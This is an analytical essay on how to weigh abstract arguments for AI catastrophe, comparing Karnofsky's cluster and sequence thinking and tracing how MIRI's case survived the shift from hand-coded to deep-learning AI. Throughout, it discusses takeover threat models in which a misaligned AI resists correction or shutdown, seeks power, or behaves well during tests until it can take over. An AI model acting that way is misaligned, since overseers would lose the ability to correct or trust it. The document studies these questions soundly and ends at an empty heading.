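# Cluster thinking and sequence thinking in weighing abstract AI risk arguments

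## The two styles of thinking and the change in expected AI

In the 2000s, before anyone knew how to build advanced AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worked out several of the arguments that it could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the future away from people. They usually illustrated these arguments with a program that a few people write by hand and that then rewrites its own code. Developers instead came to build AI with deep learning, which means adjusting the many numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs score well on training data. If people's confidence in catastrophe came from an argument about one kind of AI, what should happen to that confidence when developers build another kind?

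The answer isn't obvious, because the arguments are about advanced AI in general, not only hand-written programs, and use abstract terms such as goals and optimisation. But readers need something to imagine, and the self-rewriting program gave them a system model, which is a concrete picture of how an advanced AI would come about and work. Some people will think the picture only illustrated the arguments and that little has changed, while others will suspect that it was a large part of why the arguments were persuasive. Which reaction comes naturally to someone depends partly on how they think arguments should be combined.

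### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways of weighing arguments in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the matter, breaks it into key questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply. The reasoning has the form "A, and B, and C; therefore X". In cluster thinking, a person considers several perspectives, asks what each would imply on its own, and weighs those conclusions against each other, limiting the weight of the less reliable ones. A perspective can be an elaborate model or a crude generalization such as "plans like this tend to go badly".

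Both styles involve weighing evidence, but at different stages. A sequence thinker weighs it within a single model, one premise at a time, and can bring ten considerations to bear on premise B alone. A cluster thinker weighs the conclusions of several models against each other.

Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research meant to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for each and then applies discounts. The vaccine estimate loses 50% because costs and evidence may look better than they are, and another 50% for doubts about the organisation. The space estimate loses 95% for being speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to favour the other charity, and 95% because charities of the vaccine sort have a better record. Together, these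 discounts leave the vaccine charity with a quarter of its estimated value and the space charity with 1/8,000. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, and an estimate that counts everyone who might ever live on other planets easily exceeds that.

The cluster thinker has the same numbers. She counts the calculation as a point in favour of the space charity, notes how shaky it is, and weighs it against expert opinion, the track record and the quality of the organisation. She trusts all of those more, and they all favour vaccines.

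She uses "shaky" to mean lacking in robustness. Karnofsky admits that he defines robustness loosely, but it is roughly the probability that a conclusion would stay the same if someone improved the reasoning behind it or had better information. An estimate given to four decimal places may still have hardly any robustness. Cluster thinkers use sandboxing, which means capping the weight of a perspective that has little robustness, however extreme its conclusion. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. Regression to normality, which often accompanies sandboxing, means demanding stronger support for a conclusion the stranger its implications are. One way to model it is to add "conventional wisdom is correct" to the list of perspectives.

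Karnofsky does not present cluster thinking as a reason to ignore odd calculations. Both thinkers in the example use the same facts and calculate the expected value. Where a calculation is robust enough, as in much of engineering, the two styles give the same answer. Cluster thinking also doesn't make an uncertain claim improbable. Someone who decides that an argument for extinction is unreliable has lost a reason to expect extinction, but hasn't learned that it is unlikely. They have to rely on whatever other reasons they have for thinking it likely or unlikely.

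Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected in the comments to the cap on the weight of uncertain arguments. He argued that an imaginable nuclear meltdown ought to be able to outweigh any number of surer considerations about rudeness and company policy. Karnofsky replied that certainty limits how much weight a perspective can have but doesn't determine its actual weight. Extraordinarily uncertain arguments can matter only a little, but moderately certain ones can matter a lot when they concern something very important. The weight of an abstract argument for AI catastrophe therefore depends largely on whether it is moderately or extraordinarily uncertain, and people who agree on every premise can still disagree about that.

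### From decisions to probabilities

Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking produces "better decisions", and he says explicitly that he does not mean "correct beliefs". The cluster thinker who picks the vaccine charity has not settled on a figure for the chance of space colonisation, and many different figures would fit her choice. Anyone who uses the method to estimate the probability of catastrophe is therefore extending it beyond what Karnofsky defended, and should explain why it would work there.

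Some of Karnofsky's reasons for favoring cluster thinking are good grounds for caution about acting on an argument, but they do little to show how probable its conclusion is. He imagines a drunk person following a chain of reasoning that recommends jumping from a height, and he points to fanatics who use distant benefits to justify immediate, certain harms.

Two of Karnofsky's other arguments look more useful. He argues that successful prediction systems combine several models and keep any single one from dominating, which is a claim about forecasts and therefore about beliefs. He also warns that one wrong or missing number can ruin the result of a long chain of estimates. For example, the economist Robin Hanson had defended cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of later revival, with ten propositions that he rated at 50 to 80% each. If the correct probability for one of them was 1 in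 100,000, the overall estimate would be far too high.

That second reason applies less clearly to catastrophes than to plans, though. A plan needs all its steps, so overlooking a condition nearly always makes the plan look better than it is, and Karnofsky can fairly say that correcting the mistake brings us closer to the normal view. But a catastrophe can happen by more than one route. Overlooking a condition makes a given route look too likely, while overlooking a whole route makes the catastrophe look too unlikely, and there is no general rule about which error is larger.

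Sandboxing needs adapting too. In the charity case, the extreme number is a magnitude with no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. The nearest equivalent of "100,000 times as promising" is a claim of near-certainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an abstract argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, a survey of experts 5%, and the record of past technological scares 2%. A plain average is 35%, almost all of it from the abstract argument. If that argument gets a tenth of the weight and the other two split the rest equally, the result is 13%. Raising the 99% to 99.99% would barely change this result, as sandboxing intends. But the method doesn't determine whether the argument's weight should be a tenth or a third.

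Karnofsky also thought the world needed more sequence thinking, even more than it needed cluster thinking, because explicit chains of reasoning expose their assumptions to criticism and lead to deeper understanding. He thought one sign of such understanding was the ability to predict well in radically unfamiliar settings, where patterns from familiar ones stop working. Advanced AI is surely such a setting. He also admitted that he had at first dismissed as naive some views about the worst global risks that he later found well researched, and he eventually changed his mind about AI risk in particular. His companion piece, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, treats both styles as imperfect approximations of an ideal way of thinking.

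### The AI that people expected in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on their shared blog in late 2008 is one of the fullest records of the older system model. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some later material. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden rise in ability.

In Yudkowsky's picture, a small group of programmers gains some insight into how intelligence works and writes a program that is at first less intelligent than they are, though much faster. The program can change its own code, and each change that makes it more intelligent also makes it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. With a fixed return of *m* a year, total gains grow linearly, reaching *mt* after *t* years. If gains feed back into the rate of growth, so that *dy/dt = my*, they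 grow as *e^(mt)*. He did not think anyone could calculate the real curve. He expected the process either to fizzle out or to run away, because a gradual climb at a pace comfortable for humans would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He thought it would run away at the latest when the program could write its own textbook of AI theory. Whether that took a week or two years did not affect his core argument.

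The program's eventual goals would depend on how well its makers understood it. Yudkowsky wrote that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build something that altered itself haphazardly. Its values would drift until it was smart enough to guarantee its own changes, and then they would become permanently fixed. He hoped instead for an AI whose designers understood it deeply enough to prove that its criterion for choosing actions would stay the same through a billion self-modifications. This is a very strict version of alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what its developers or users intend.

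Yudkowsky suspected that a midsize computer cluster, correctly programmed, could do high-grade thinking faster than a human. He used the phrase now associated with this view, "a brain in a box in a basement", in a live debate with Hanson on 29 June 2011, although it is often dated to 2008, and he credited it to somebody else. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he guessed that the field needed about ten more insights as big as the modern theory of causality, and he pictured the first working prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor, roughly what a laptop had.

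He did not want to use neural networks. In a post of 7 December 2008, he recalled being asked whether he was using them and answering, "I think emphatically not." He objected that people admired neural networks for solving problems in ways nobody understood. He saw not understanding one's own AI as a defect that leaves one with no grounds for expecting it to behave well. He still thought AI could be built without understanding, since copying a brain neuron by neuron or rerunning evolution on an enormous computer would eventually work.

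He also said it would count against his view "to some degree" if researchers gradually improved a mind that was good at many tasks but unable to redesign itself, and its progress was fairly smooth, even up to average human ability. He thought this less likely. He said his analysis would be wrong if such a mind kept improving smoothly, even past very clever humans, without ever gaining insight into its own workings or undergoing an intelligence explosion.

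Hanson doubted that insights could matter so much. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together multiply it by about a million, which he thought nowhere near enough for one project to overtake the world. He expected progress to come from content, meaning the many small, separate pieces of knowledge in a system, built up by many developers who share their work. He also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Neither man had deep learning in mind, but developers went on to do something close to what Hanson had dismissed, although the raw data turned out to be mostly human writing, which is a kind of content.

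### What arrived instead

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a neural network with billions of parameters set at random. Developers train it on trillions of words of text. At each point the network gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word), and a training program compares this with the word that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to that word. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, then makes all the changes together, without a programmer choosing them. After enough repetitions the network has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these all help it predict text.

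Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then let it produce its own and adjust its parameters so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The scores come from human raters, other models, or automatic checks, such as whether code runs.

Unlike in the basement scenario, AI now improves through training rather than coding. People still write code, but it specifies how to adjust a model's parameters. The model's abilities lie in those parameters, which nobody can read the way they would read a program. The scarce ingredient has also changed from insight to data and computing power. New network designs and training methods still matter, but they need huge amounts of both to produce results, and this requires large organisations. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) counts the 2008 scenario as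 a prediction that has very probably failed, and attributes the scenario's emphasis on code rather than computing power to the AI methods that prevailed at the time.

In the older picture, a designer tries to write a goal into the program. Developers of a language model write a scoring rule, but the rule only grades outputs during training, and the finished model does not contain it as an instruction to follow. The model ends up with tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, which its developers discover largely by testing. This contrast is less clean than the others, because the older discussion also included learned goals, though not in the design that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build. His 2008 posts describe an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people to value happiness, and fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

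### p(doom) and calibration

The estimate in dispute is usually called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Two people's figures may not be comparable, because one covers the next ten years and the other the whole century, or because one assumes that somebody builds AI far more capable than people and the other includes the chance that nobody will. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky remembered his figure for the early 2010s as around 50%, and that by 2022 he was publicly expressing virtual certainty. So the best-known advocate of the basement picture grew more pessimistic during the years in which AI moved away from it, though he may have had good reason to.

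The usual way to check such numbers is to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts. Among a hundred independent forecasts of 10%, about ten should come true, give or take three, and if thirty do, the forecasts are poorly calibrated. A single forecast can't be checked this way. If someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance, either outcome is consistent with the forecast, because they expected no catastrophe but events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

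The outcome would still be some evidence. The absence of a catastrophe is nine times as probable on an estimate of 10% as on one of 90%, but only about 1.08 times as probable on an estimate of 3% as on one of 10%. One outcome can therefore count heavily against an extreme forecast while barely helping to choose between moderate ones. Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so any record that people can ever consult will show that it has not happened yet.

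The remaining option is to judge forecasters, or their methods, on other questions, as Hanson urged in the 2008 debate. He wrote that a good test of a forecasting method uses many similar forecasts over a short time and compares them with those of rival methods, and that only a method that has done well in such a test deserves trust on distant matters. Yudkowsky asked how that advice would have served an observer who was trying to foresee human intelligence using only ideas that could be tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had an adequate basis for a forecast.

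Yudkowsky also worried that the past usually fits more than one explanation. Computing power has grown steadily for decades, but the record doesn't show whether it grows with time, with money or with researchers' effort, and these explanations lead to different predictions once computers do the research. Even a trend that continues can lead to a wrong forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the brain's computing power with the growth of computers and expected AI by about 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky note that the supercomputers of 2008 were more powerful than he had predicted, but AI had not arrived.

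## The view that the argument survives a change of architecture

Yudkowsky may have been right about the consequences of advanced AI even though he was wrong about how people would build it. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, hold that the core of their argument never depended on AI's architecture, the general way developers build it. They add that deep learning makes the danger worse.

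Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, present the current form of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" is artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book separates "hard calls" about how the future will unfold from "easy calls" about where it is heading. A person who plays the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves, and Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity can be equally sure of losing to a superintelligence. On this view, the prediction of a self-rewriting program in a basement was a hard call, and its failure does not count against the easy call that humanity would lose.

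The chess comparison is weaker than it seems. People are sure Stockfish will win because chess programs have beaten the best human players for years. No such record exists for superintelligence, so a confident prediction about it has to rest on the argument's premises.

### The chain, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers asked where he could find those premises written out, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI supplied a list in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). By AGI (artificial general intelligence), Bensinger means AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do. He warned that nobody expects ruin because of a crisp deduction, and described the real reason as "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in a 2021 discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had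 summarised Yudkowsky's "main argument" in four steps. Yudkowsky said he had tailored the answers Shah was summarising to one person's questions and would have stressed other points to somebody else.

This sounds more like cluster thinking than sequence thinking, although many lines of evidence can also feed into a single model. Outsiders can check a chain of reasoning more easily than an overall impression. Bensinger's list, the book and MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) share four main premises, which assume that somebody builds AI far more capable than people.

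| Premise | Main reason for it | Does it depend on the architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very capable AI steers towards outcomes | Long, difficult tasks require it | No |
| 2. Most goals make power useful | Resources and control help with almost anything | No |
| 3. Training does not reliably produce the intended goal | Developers can reward behaviour but cannot inspect or set goals | Yes, in its current form |
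| 4. Nobody can correct a failure at high capability | The AI would resist, and there may be no second try | Not in its wording, but partly in its support |

The first premise uses a thin notion of wanting. In the *Resources for Chapter 3* page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has feelings. Bensinger adds that it needn't have a model of itself, a single goal, or a separate component where the goal is stored. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal, because plans keep going wrong and only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish the job. The clearest example of such a relentless machine is again Stockfish, which is the older kind of AI, since its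 programmers wrote the rules of chess and the search for winning moves by hand.

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger also gives a version of the argument that hardly mentions AI. He imagines all the plans that would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious project, such as inventing a fast simulation of a whole human brain. Someone picks one at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, and carries it out. He thinks this would very probably kill everyone, regardless of what produced the plan, because plans for very hard projects work better if they also gather resources and remove threats.

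That argument depends on almost nothing about architecture. But no developer picks plans at random, so Bensinger also has to claim that current machine learning is on track to produce something more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. This second claim does depend on the method used to build the system. A model trained on human writing may be an exception, and he answers that a system can predict humans without resembling them, just as a system can predict clouds without being one. That seems right about prediction, but it leaves open how far such a model's plans would differ from human ones.

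The second premise is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and controls more resources. Bensinger points out that the argument requires a strong form of this, in which most goals favour killing everyone if an easy and reliable opportunity arises, not just acquiring more computers. He thinks they do, because people use resources and might build a rival AI. The book compares this to our treatment of orangutans, whose forests people clear without ill will. None of this refers to how the AI was built, but it assumes that the AI cares too little about people to spare them, which the third premise has to establish.

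The book's case for the third premise is mostly about deep learning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow modern AIs rather than engineer them, much as a gardener can supply soil, water and light without understanding photosynthesis. Training also shapes goals only indirectly. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no nutritional value. An AI rewarded when people express approval might likewise end up wanting something that only accompanied approval during training. With enough power, it might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something stranger. The book also cites some behaviour of current models as evidence.

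MIRI divides the difficulty into choosing the right goal, which it calls outer alignment, and getting any particular goal into the AI, which it calls inner alignment. Stories about badly worded wishes illustrate the first. MIRI now considers the second more fundamental and says developers are far from being able to "make wishes" at all. In Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, programmers hoped to write a goal into the AI and prove that it would last, so the third premise now has a rather different justification. A premise can survive a change of architecture in this way, but only if the new justification is sound on its own.

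Bensinger can still rely on a more general argument. Possible minds vary enormously, and a mind's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so an AI will not share human values if nobody tries to give it those values. This argument covers only developers who don't try. How likely other developers are to succeed depends on their methods. Shah accepted in 2021 that goal-directed planning was a major danger and that developers would build AI capable of it. He still thought it "non-trivially probable" that the planning would be aimed at a good enough goal without much alignment effort. Someone can therefore accept nearly all of the first premise and still be much less worried than Yudkowsky because of their view of the third.

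There are two reasons for the fourth premise. First, it follows from the first two premises that an AI with the wrong goal would treat attempts to change it or switch it off as obstacles. Second, according to MIRI, tests reveal little because an AI with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has a chance, and an AI could behave well until the chance came. Developers can therefore check their theory of how it will behave only by giving it the chance, and if the theory is wrong, they don't get another try.

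Both reasons apply to any architecture, but the second matters more for neural networks, because their developers have to rely on tests rather than the proofs Yudkowsky hoped AI designers would use. MIRI grants that a theory of intelligence could in principle connect behaviour in training with behaviour afterwards, but it thinks the field is nowhere near having one.

Even the assumption that somebody builds such an AI can depend on the architecture. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers one reading of the book's central claim, that superintelligence built "using current techniques" causes catastrophe, and breaks it into four parts that must all hold. The first is that current techniques can reach superintelligence. If they cannot, the warning may be true but describes something that never happens.

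Bensinger thinks the picture of a chain is misleading in one respect. He says that many paths lead to disaster and few to a good future, so survival requires a series of things to go right. But his claim about the paths holds only if the premises above are largely correct, so someone who doubts the third premise has no reason to accept it.

### Two claims about deep learning

MIRI makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the core premises hold for any powerful optimiser, meaning any system that is very good at bringing about particular outcomes. The second is that deep learning is an especially bad way to build one, because developers get a capable system without understanding its goals. If they had needed to understand intelligence before they could program it, they would at least have had that understanding when they tried to direct it.

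Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that learning to read the networks would do less to fix this than people hope. Anyone who understood a network well enough to aim it at a chosen goal would also see where its reasoning was wasteful or confused, and could use that knowledge to make it more capable. He guesses that the first big gains would be in capability, before any in alignment.

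If only the first claim is true, the arrival of deep learning is no reason to change one's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If the second is also true, the estimate should go up. Neither claim would lower it, which is partly why some critics call the position unfalsifiable.

The second claim limits how much the first can prove. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. But MIRI also says there are probably ways, in principle, to build AI without the defects it describes, and Bensinger writes that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. Neither statement would make sense if the premises about powerful optimisers in general alone made catastrophe nearly certain. Much of the 90% must therefore come from the methods developers now use, the shortage of time, or both.

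Bensinger relied on the same distinction when an online commenter told him that MIRI had "bet heavily" against deep learning and lost heavily. He agreed in two respects. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be a big deal, and had thought that other methods, neither neural networks nor old-fashioned symbolic programming, would reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. MIRI had also put its research effort into kinds of AI that looked easier to align, which Bensinger said it had expected to fail but considered worth trying. But he said MIRI had not lost a bet that deep learning would be too opaque to align. He was as pessimistic about that as ever, and asked the commenter to describe a path to a good outcome if the first AGI came from the methods of 2021.

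The commenter thought an AI's character depends much more on its training data and environment than on its architecture, so that an AGI trained only on Atari games would be nothing to fear. He wanted researchers to work out how the brain produces empathy and altruism, build something similar, and refine it in simulated worlds. Like MIRI's view, his makes architecture unimportant, but it leads to a more hopeful conclusion. He still said that even a 1% risk would justify treating the problem as an emergency.

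Bensinger replied that such research was for a future in which people had plenty of time. He expected them to have a few months to a few years after the first AGI before somebody destroyed the world with one. He thought that researchers could align even neural networks given enough time, and that an AGI only as well aligned as a human would remove nearly all of the existential risk.

He was right that these are different predictions. Someone can be wrong about which technology will succeed but right that it will be hard to make safe, just as a person who never expected nuclear power to work might still have been right about the waste. But asking a critic for a path to safety makes sense only if catastrophe will happen without one, and that depends on the third premise, which the critic was disputing.

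### What deep learning changed in Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky discussed his own change of mind with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writings had focused too much on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, which drove the 2008 scenario. He said that even powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. He worried that Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake with consequentialism, by which he meant choosing actions by their expected results, roughly what the first premise describes.

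Yudkowsky answered that his view of how AI becomes powerful had "shifted a lot" in response to deep learning and AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He had concentrated on an interesting route, self-improvement, and missed a boring one, in which a company runs a learning program on 10,000 specialised chips and makes real progress. He blamed this partly on his debate with Hanson, in which he had looked for the strongest reply to Hanson's objections and had not considered that the objections might fail for a duller reason.

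He also later changed his mind about how far the method would go. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had passed the point where he had thought the method would stop, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

He did not change his mind about higher levels of ability, and told Ngo that if people lose control of a sufficiently smart AGI, it will "FOOM". He also said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how an AGI would go far beyond human level, not how AI would reach human-level generality. The 2008 posts don't entirely fit this, because the program in them is still less intelligent than its makers when it starts rewriting itself. He had predicted more about the early stages of AI's progress than he later remembered.

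Yudkowsky defended his argument as correct but about the wrong subject. He said his claims about self-improvement were still true of AIs that improve themselves, but something else happened first. He compared this to a start-up whose theory of how to serve a million users may have been perfectly good, but which failed because it couldn't hire enough programmers to write the app.

Ngo replied that the older argument had needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along and make the abstraction irrelevant, and that the argument was incorrect once this premise was included. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that he had learned to say such things out loud. Ngo then said that the present argument from consequentialism to extinction needs the same kind of premise, and that expecting a surprising revolution would make the argument harder to believe even if nobody knew which revolution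 was coming. By his reasoning, someone who was told in 2008 that AI would go through such a revolution should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AI risk.

Yudkowsky answered that he already allowed for unexpected good news, which he called a miracle. He put the chance of a miracle saving humanity below 10%, largely because he thought people were unprepared to use one. He also saw no reason to expect a surprise in that particular place. He compared expecting a revolution that brings exactly the benefits one needs to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

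Ngo seems right that the premise is necessary and that one big surprise makes another more believable. But these points alone don't show that catastrophe is less likely. The surprise that came was bad news by Yudkowsky's standards, since it brought capability sooner and with less understanding. Another surprise could make consequentialism less relevant and still leave people in danger for a different reason. Ngo's point is a reason to be less confident in any single route to catastrophe, including the one through premises 1 to 4.

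They also disagreed about how to tell whether an abstraction is good. Ngo asked for predictions made in advance, because he wanted to distinguish a precise idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test for such ideas, which he considered more like probability theory than Newton's theory of gravity. He thought people should instead ask how anyone knows that the real thing ends up looking close to the abstraction. That is a good question about trained networks, and answering it requires facts about them.

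Later, in his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky said that it is optimists who depend on abstraction. He said they can speak of an AI that "just helps humans" and imagine something powerful when asked about its power and something harmless when asked about its safety. He preferred to picture an AI that sends megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators, which lay trillions of atoms in place, so no human could check what the instructions would do. This picture is concrete about the task but contains almost nothing about the AI. That explains why he felt he had lost so little when he lost the system model of 2008. It also means the picture shows why people couldn't check such a plan, but not what the AI that wrote it would be trying to do.

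### Deep learning or older reasoning

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is sceptical of high estimates of the risk, raised this question in 2025, in an online discussion of a text from 1879 that seemed to anticipate modern fears about AI. He saw a tension between saying that people understood the danger in the nineteenth century and saying that the case rests on a technical understanding of deep learning. If abstract reasoning available in the nineteenth century supports an estimate of 5%, and watching deep learning raises it to 95%, then most of the confidence comes from deep learning. If the abstract reasoning already supported 95%, deep learning adds little. Barnett thought MIRI was closer to the first case, and cited the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which warns about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques".

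Another participant, Garrett Baker, replied that Barnett had confused two probabilities. One is the chance of doom, and the other is the chance of doom given that AGI comes soon. They are related as follows:

P(doom) = P(soon) × P(doom | soon) + P(not soon) × P(doom | not soon)

In an example with invented numbers, a person puts the chance of doom at 90% if AGI comes soon and 30% if it doesn't. If they think there is a 10% chance of AGI soon, their total chance of doom is 36%. If rapid progress raises their chance of AGI soon to 80%, the total rises to 78%. The person has learned only that AI is improving quickly, which they can see from test scores without any theory of neural networks.

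Barnett objected that expecting AGI soon doesn't by itself justify expecting doom, since it was always reasonable to think AGI would come eventually. He suggested that if short timelines are frightening, it must be because they mean AGI will come from a riskier method. But there is another reason, based on Bensinger's remark about 200 years. If alignment takes decades of work, learning that only a few years are left is bad news whatever the method, so Baker's reply holds up on this point.

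But it doesn't settle where the 90% comes from. "AGI soon" meant something different in 2008 than it does now. Suppose someone in 2008 thought that AGI, if it came soon, had an 80% chance of being designed by hand, with a 70% risk of doom, and a 20% chance of being a neural network, with a 95% risk. Their estimate of the risk given AGI soon was then 75%, and it rises to 95% once it is clear that AGI will be a neural network. Someone who made the same guesses but put the risk from neural networks at 30% would go from 62% to 30%. The conditional probability stays the same only if the two kinds of AI are equally dangerous, and MIRI says they aren't.

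MIRI's central claim is also conditional. MIRI holds that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Because the claim assumes that such AI is developed, a change in the probability that AGI comes soon can't explain confidence in it.

Baker also cited search results from Arbital, a website that holds much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. A search for "deep learning" gave two results, while "utility function", a term for a numerical ranking of outcomes, gave five pages. These results show what the arguments were about when Yudkowsky wrote them, mostly between 2015 and 2017, but not how much confidence the arguments justified or what has supported that confidence since.

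A third participant gave what seems the best answer to Barnett. On this account, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI will go well only if somebody has a detailed theory of how to put human values into a form that a machine can optimise, and they think deep learning is about to produce superhuman optimisation without one. Their confidence comes both from the older reasoning that such a theory is necessary and from the arrival of deep learning, which shows that people probably won't have one in time. This removes the tension Barnett saw. But the older reasoning includes the belief that training can't give an AI good enough goals unless its developers have such a theory, and nobody could have tested that belief on neural networks in 1879 or done much to test it in 2008.

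## The view that confidence should have fallen

Some critics, several of whom worry about advanced AI themselves, think people should not have stayed nearly certain of catastrophe once the basement scenario no longer seemed likely. They argue that the early arguments never justified so much confidence, and that people should have noticed this when a very different kind of AI arrived.

### Garfinkel's doubts about the early arguments

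Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out his doubts in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He mainly discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the fullest version of the arguments that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed.

Garfinkel thought these arguments relied on imprecise concepts such as "goals" and "optimisation power". A chess program's goal is easy to identify from its written rule for scoring positions, but it is much harder to say what a trained network's goal is, or whether it has one.

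Garfinkel also distrusted the toy thought experiments. In the best known, someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns the whole planet into them. The intended lesson is that human values are too intricate to write down. Garfinkel pointed out that programmers can't write down how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter either, yet machine learning systems had learned to do both. MIRI would now answer that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, which may be right but is a different argument from the one about paperclips.

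His other main worry was that the scenarios involved a sudden jump, in which one system goes from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful. If ability grows gradually, weaker AIs will show the problems first, while people can still correct them. He also expected developers to improve an AI's abilities and its goals together. Nobody can sell a household robot that keeps breaking china, for example, so its makers have to fix its goals before it is much use.

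Two years later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel examined the support for the 2008 scenario, in which a small team with little computing power could set off an intelligence explosion. He found four main reasons for it in the debate with Hanson: a person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte; the brain doesn't look all that complicated next to a computer operating system; a small change in brain design seems to separate humans from chimpanzees; and natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind.

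Garfinkel thought these reasons far too weak for such an extreme prediction. Even if the size of the genome shows that ten million lines of code would be enough for a program that can learn to do anything a person can, the learning might still take an enormous amount of computing power, and progress would then depend more on computers than on insight. Large language models are somewhat similar, since their training code is short but running it takes a huge amount of computing power. The genome argument is therefore as consistent with AI built in a data centre as with AI built in a basement.

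Garfinkel's explanation is that the failed scenario reflected the programming methods of its day. If those methods could shape Yudkowsky's predictions without his noticing, they could also have shaped arguments that seemed to be about AI in general.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen defended Yudkowsky in the comments. He said Yudkowsky had never claimed that neural networks couldn't work, only that they would be extremely dangerous when they did. He also thought deep learning fit Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's, because a general-purpose design in a few dozen lines of code had replaced many specialised programs. Branwen has a point about simplicity and generality, but he also mentions the vast increase in computing power that made those few dozen lines useful, and the basement scenario depended on cheap computing.

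### Whether the sudden jump was a premise

A wrong prediction about speed matters less if the jump only illustrated the classic arguments, but Garfinkel thinks it was one of their core premises. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that he couldn't remember anyone calling it necessary. He thought it made little difference whether AI took one week or four years to go far beyond human intelligence.

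Garfinkel answered with examples. In a 2016 exchange with economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky listed three claims that he said together made unfriendly AI a critical problem: an AI can have any goal, most goals make power useful, and AIs may gain ability very rapidly or end up with very large advantages. *Superintelligence* has two chapters on fast takeoff and the advantage it might give before it discusses what an AI would want. Several papers by people at MIRI have "intelligence explosion" in their titles.

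These examples show that the sudden jump was prominent, although the third item on Yudkowsky's list allows for a large advantage that builds slowly. Habryka then conceded that the classic arguments assume a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years, and said things would look very different if AI spent more than five years at around human level.

Anyone who accepts even this much needs a good reason to be confident about the speed of takeoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% after a fast takeoff and 20% after a slow one. If they think a fast takeoff is 60% likely, their overall estimate of catastrophe is 65%. To be nearly certain of catastrophe, they would have to be nearly certain of a fast takeoff or think a slow one is almost as deadly.

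### Coherence arguments

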